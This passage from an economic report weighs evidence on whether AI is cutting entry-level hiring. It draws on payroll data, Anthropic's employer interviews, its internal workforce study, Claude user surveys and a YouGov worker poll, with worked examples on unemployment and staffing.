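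The numbers are also small relative to the whole economy. In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed occupation groups. The table follows 100 workers of that age.

| Jobs for workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| In more exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| In less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 | 47 |
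| All | 100 | 98 | 110 |

The age group's total employment fell by only 2%, because growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. Compared with the last column, 12 jobs in every 110 are missing. But this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are at most slightly more than 1% of all jobs. If each had left someone looking for work, unemployment would be about one percentage point higher. Many of those people are studying or working elsewhere, so the real effect must be smaller, and three and a half years of other economic changes could easily hide it.

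Hiring can also fall without raising unemployment if fewer people lose or leave their jobs. Let s be the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f the share of unemployed people who find work. Ignoring people who enter or leave the labour force, unemployment settles at

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

If 1.5% of employed people become unemployed each month and 36% of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at 4%. If both shares fall by a fifth, to 1.2% and 28.8%, the rate is still 4%, but the average search for work lengthens from 2.8 months to 3.5. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, which suits people who already have a job and is hardest on those looking for their first.

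Such a market can appear without AI. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute young workers' difficulties to the business cycle. A general hiring freeze could also look like an effect of AI, because jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of the people entering them are first-time workers in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the age at which people start work differs less between exposed and other jobs.

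A low unemployment rate of this kind can also rise without unusually high layoffs. If layoffs in the example returned to their old level while hiring stayed low, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 5%.

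## What employers and workers report

Payroll records can show that a company hired fewer young people, but usually only someone inside the company knows whether AI was the reason. In 2026, Anthropic's economists interviewed business customers, studied Anthropic's own workforce and surveyed Claude users about their jobs. The answers cover decisions that don't appear in usage records, though people can be wrong about why they hired less or have reasons not to be frank.

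### Companies that use Claude

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies included AI start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. The study's main counts appear in two summaries, Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) and *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu).

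| What companies reported | Number, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Less hiring because of AI | about 39 |
| More hiring because of AI | 10 |
| Less outsourced work | 9 |
| Someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position | 2 |

These are numbers of companies, not jobs, so one large employer's hiring freeze could outweigh the added hiring at all ten companies that hired more. Those ten mostly wanted people to roll out AI tools, and some of that work may end once the tools are running.

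The nine companies that cut outsourcing did so in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Offshore contractors in particular lost work, which Anthropic's economists flagged as a possible early warning for the international business services industry, according to Faisal. Studies of US payrolls and unemployment would miss these losses, because US employment data don't cover a programmer in Manila whose American client stops sending work.

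One company deployed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query databases themselves.

Neely objects that writing and defending those queries is how junior analysts learn which results to question. At a law firm in the study, AI now drafts some documents, and junior lawyers review the drafts with senior ones so that the juniors still develop judgement. The two employers had similar technology but made opposite decisions about juniors, so AI's capabilities alone don't determine what happens to junior staff.

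### Higher output and fewer hires

Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, according to Huxiu. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. About half of the output-raising uses sped up or extended existing work, and the rest improved the company's products or created new ones.

It would be easy to read the 55% as the press read the 52% augmentation figure, as a sign that AI mostly adds to what people do and therefore leaves their jobs alone. But a company can use AI to raise output and hire fewer people as a result. Suppose ten people at an insurer process 1,000 claims a month, and AI lets each of them handle 40% more. The number of staff the insurer needs is then

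staff needed = 10 × growth in claims ÷ 1.4

where a 50% rise in claims counts as growth of 1.5.

| Rise in claims | Staff needed without AI | Staff needed with AI | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 11 | Hires one person instead of five |
| 40% | 14 | 10 | Hires nobody |
| 10% | 11 | 8 | Leaves two posts empty when people resign |

In every row the insurer processes more claims than before and lays nobody off, so its managers can truthfully say that AI raised output. Most of the reduced hiring in Anthropic's interviews resembled the first two rows, where companies expected to grow without hiring the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from companies not replacing people who resigned.

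The comparison with hiring "without AI" is also the weakest part of what employers report. If AI made the insurer cheaper or faster, that may have attracted some of the new claims. Without AI, claims might have risen by only 10% instead of 50%, and the insurer would have needed 11 people, the same number as it needs with AI. One start-up told Anthropic that it would need four times as many employees without AI. But it might have run out of money with four times the payroll, so its estimate doesn't show that AI eliminated three quarters of its jobs.

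Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent American business, so the two-thirds figure can't be used as an estimate for the whole economy. All of the companies use Claude, and such companies presumably find more uses for AI than the average employer, which would make reduced hiring more common among them. There were 66 interviews at 58 companies, so the evidence about most companies comes from a single interview. The interviews were anonymous, which probably encouraged frankness, but the interviewers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

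Managers may not know how much time AI saves. An executive at one company discovered that employees were keeping quiet about the ten hours a week it saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Employers can't cut hiring in response to time savings they don't know about, so the effect on jobs could grow as managers find out, even if the technology stays the same.

### Anthropic's own workforce

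Anthropic's study of itself had much better data, though for only one firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as a possible "leading indicator" because it has reorganised its work so thoroughly around AI. The researchers had personnel records, usage data, calendars, internal messages, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

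Since early 2025, the share of junior employees among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that these figures are shares, and that the company tripled in size and hires more technical staff than before. The number of junior employees could therefore have risen.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 210 are junior, and hires another 1,400, of whom only 126 (9%) are junior. If nobody leaves or gets promoted, it ends up with 2,400 technical staff, including 336 juniors. The junior share has fallen from 21% to 14%, as at Anthropic, but the number of juniors has grown by 60%. If 27% of the new hires had been junior, there would have been 378 junior openings, so graduates have two thirds fewer openings than they would have had at that rate, even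 though the company employs more juniors than before.

The junior share of hires is also better evidence than the junior share of staff, because promotions don't affect it. When a junior engineer is promoted to a senior role, the junior share of staff falls even if hiring hasn't changed.

By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour of human work. Agents first worked more hours than people in March, in a count that also included agents running without an employee's direction. But an agent's hour is hard to compare with a person's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human. If the six hours include such waiting, only about 1.2 of them were work.

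Output per person is more informative. Engineers' code commits (changes saved to shared software) increased fivefold in six months, though the value of their work may not have risen as much. Sales staff also closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase isn't due only to more productive people joining.

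At this pace, human attention became Anthropic's scarcest resource. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. The share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

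Gans and Goldfarb's theory predicts this kind of bottleneck, with people concentrating on the part of the work that machines don't do. It helps explain why Anthropic keeps hiring but hires fewer juniors, since the remaining work calls for judging what agents have produced, and new graduates have had little practice at that. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical specialisms.

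Some Anthropic employees kept their jobs after AI took over their work. A product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 it began using AI for them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Such moves are easier at a company that is tripling in size than at one whose sales are flat. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic concedes in its own report that measures within a company can't solve the wider problem of fewer entry-level jobs.

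### Whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring

Anthropic's core technical teams began to talk of needing fewer junior staff in January 2026, soon after job advertisements for juniors had started to fall sharply. One interviewee said the team's needs changed almost overnight. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments and now have Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that the company hires more experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

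The general slump in US hiring, which complicates the payroll studies, is a poor explanation for a lower junior share at a company that was expanding so quickly. But Anthropic has changed in other ways. A larger company preparing to sell shares probably needs more people who have run big systems and departments before. It is also much better known than it was in early 2025 and may attract experienced applicants who wouldn't have considered it then. Either change would lower the junior share even if Claude had not improved.

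Within the company, the number of junior employees grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. This gives some support to the AI explanation, because the company's greater fame should have brought experienced applicants to every department. The evidence is only suggestive, since the roles with the most complex work may also be the ones where experience always mattered most.

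Managers may also have stopped hiring juniors before Claude could replace them, because they expected that it would. One employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". In such a company, a manager who asks for more junior engineers may have to explain why agents can't do the work. AI would still be the reason for the missing jobs, but an employer with the same models and less confidence in them might have kept hiring, so Anthropic's hiring may not show what other companies will do.

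Even at Anthropic, most managers didn't say that AI had led them to hire fewer people. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said it had. In *Working with AI*, two thirds of companies reported reduced hiring. Anthropic would have counted as one of those companies if its economists had interviewed a manager who hired fewer people, even though most of its managers hadn't. Counting companies can therefore make a change look more widespread than it is.

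Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it went public in November 2026, weeks after publishing the workforce study. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, sees no evidence that generative AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers. He writes that Anthropic needs unprecedented revenue growth to cover nearly $1 trillion in future spending commitments. Its registration statement values the world's knowledge work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, and Scherer takes this to mean that Anthropic's technology could do virtually all of it. However, the passage he quotes mentions only making knowledge workers more productive.

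Still, given its message to investors, Anthropic gains from reporting that agents outwork its staff six to one. That is a good reason to be wary of agent hours, a measure Anthropic chose and defined itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt the fall in junior hiring, which is simpler to count and unlikely to help Anthropic with graduates or politicians.

### What Claude users expect

For the June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

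Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year. This is slightly less than the share of US workers who ordinarily lose a job in a year, but Anthropic points out that its respondents are mostly knowledge workers in stable employment, who would normally face a lower risk. Of those who expected to lose their job, 38% gave AI as the reason, or about 4% of all respondents.

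Respondents were far more pessimistic about junior colleagues. Over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60%. Taken literally, this implies that at least a fifth of the respondents' junior colleagues would be out of a job by mid-2027, a much faster loss than any in the payroll data. Some respondents may have been estimating the chance that at least one of their junior colleagues would lose their job. For someone with five junior colleagues who each have a 17% chance of losing their job, that chance is about 60%. Early-career respondents were the most worried about losing work, and they reported the largest share of tasks that AI could do.

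Anthropic found that respondents with a higher share of automated sessions, in which they hand whole tasks to Claude, were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, and also about meaning, autonomy and human contact at work. The differences were largest for pay and for finding a job. These respondents were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

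This result could be right even if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are also right that young workers' employment has done worse in occupations where Claude use is more automated, because it concerns individuals and theirs concerns occupations. A programmer who delegates skilfully may get ahead of other programmers while the profession hires fewer beginners. A manager who gives Claude a junior analyst's work can reasonably feel secure while expecting trouble for junior analysts.

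In an earlier set of interviews, with 81,000 Claude users in December 2025, Anthropic found that people worried more about their jobs in occupations where AI was doing more of the work. The share of people who saw a threat to their job was 1.3 percentage points higher for each ten-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

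Heavy delegators may also be optimistic because they already liked AI, rather than because they delegate. People who like AI probably delegate more to it and expect more good from it. To check for this, Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, and the results barely changed. But length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm, because a long-time user may have an employer who requires it.

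The sample has other gaps that an adjustment can't fix. People who stopped using Claude after a layoff, perhaps because their employer owned the account, had no recent sessions to link. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Only 12% were women, who delegated less than men even after Anthropic accounted for occupation. The survey therefore shows only how regular Claude users see their prospects.

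### How far to trust employers' explanations

Employers know how many people they hired, but to say AI changed that number, they have to estimate how many they would have hired without it. Companies also have reasons to slant their answers. Neely reports that ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". Investors would prefer this explanation to weak sales, and ServiceNow itself sells AI software.

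Other employers may prefer to say nothing. Neely notes that a hiring freeze is politically easier than redundancies because it needs no announcement or consultation. A company that replaces departing staff with software can avoid mentioning AI. Public statements could therefore exaggerate AI's role in announced layoffs and miss much of its role in jobs that are never advertised.

In a weak labour market, employers are more likely to wrongly attribute their decisions to AI. *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that US job growth was stuck near 50,000 a month in November. In his July essay, Peter McCrory argued that the United States had been through its largest labour-market slowdown on record outside a recession. According to *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), he added that job advertisements for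 software engineers had been recovering since May 2025, faster than those for other jobs on average. A manager who hired fewer people in such a market may sincerely credit AI for a decision that the budget would have forced anyway.

An employer's explanation is much more credible when the employer can name the task, the tool and the jobs it no longer needs, as the company with the document reviewers could, than when it says only that AI has made everyone more efficient.

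Surveying workers avoids the influence of employers' motives but introduces other errors. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 US workers in summer 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said yes, roughly 95% said no, and the rest weren't sure. About 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion they connected with AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, found the result surprising. A college grant paid for part of the survey, so it doesn't depend on an AI company, although Dixon also runs a consultancy on responsible AI.

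Three percent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, and the usual margin of error gives a range of about 2% to 4%. According to Anthropic, somewhat more than one in ten US workers lose a job in an ordinary year. At that rate, AI would account for less than a tenth of job losses over the three and a half years Dixon asked about.

Asking workers whether they have lost a job to AI is a useful check on claims that AI has already caused mass layoffs, as long as people know why they lost their jobs. Some will blame AI for a cut that had other causes, and others will never learn that software took over their work. The question also covers only jobs that people once had, so a graduate who applied for fifty junior posts and found most of them withdrawn would have to answer no.
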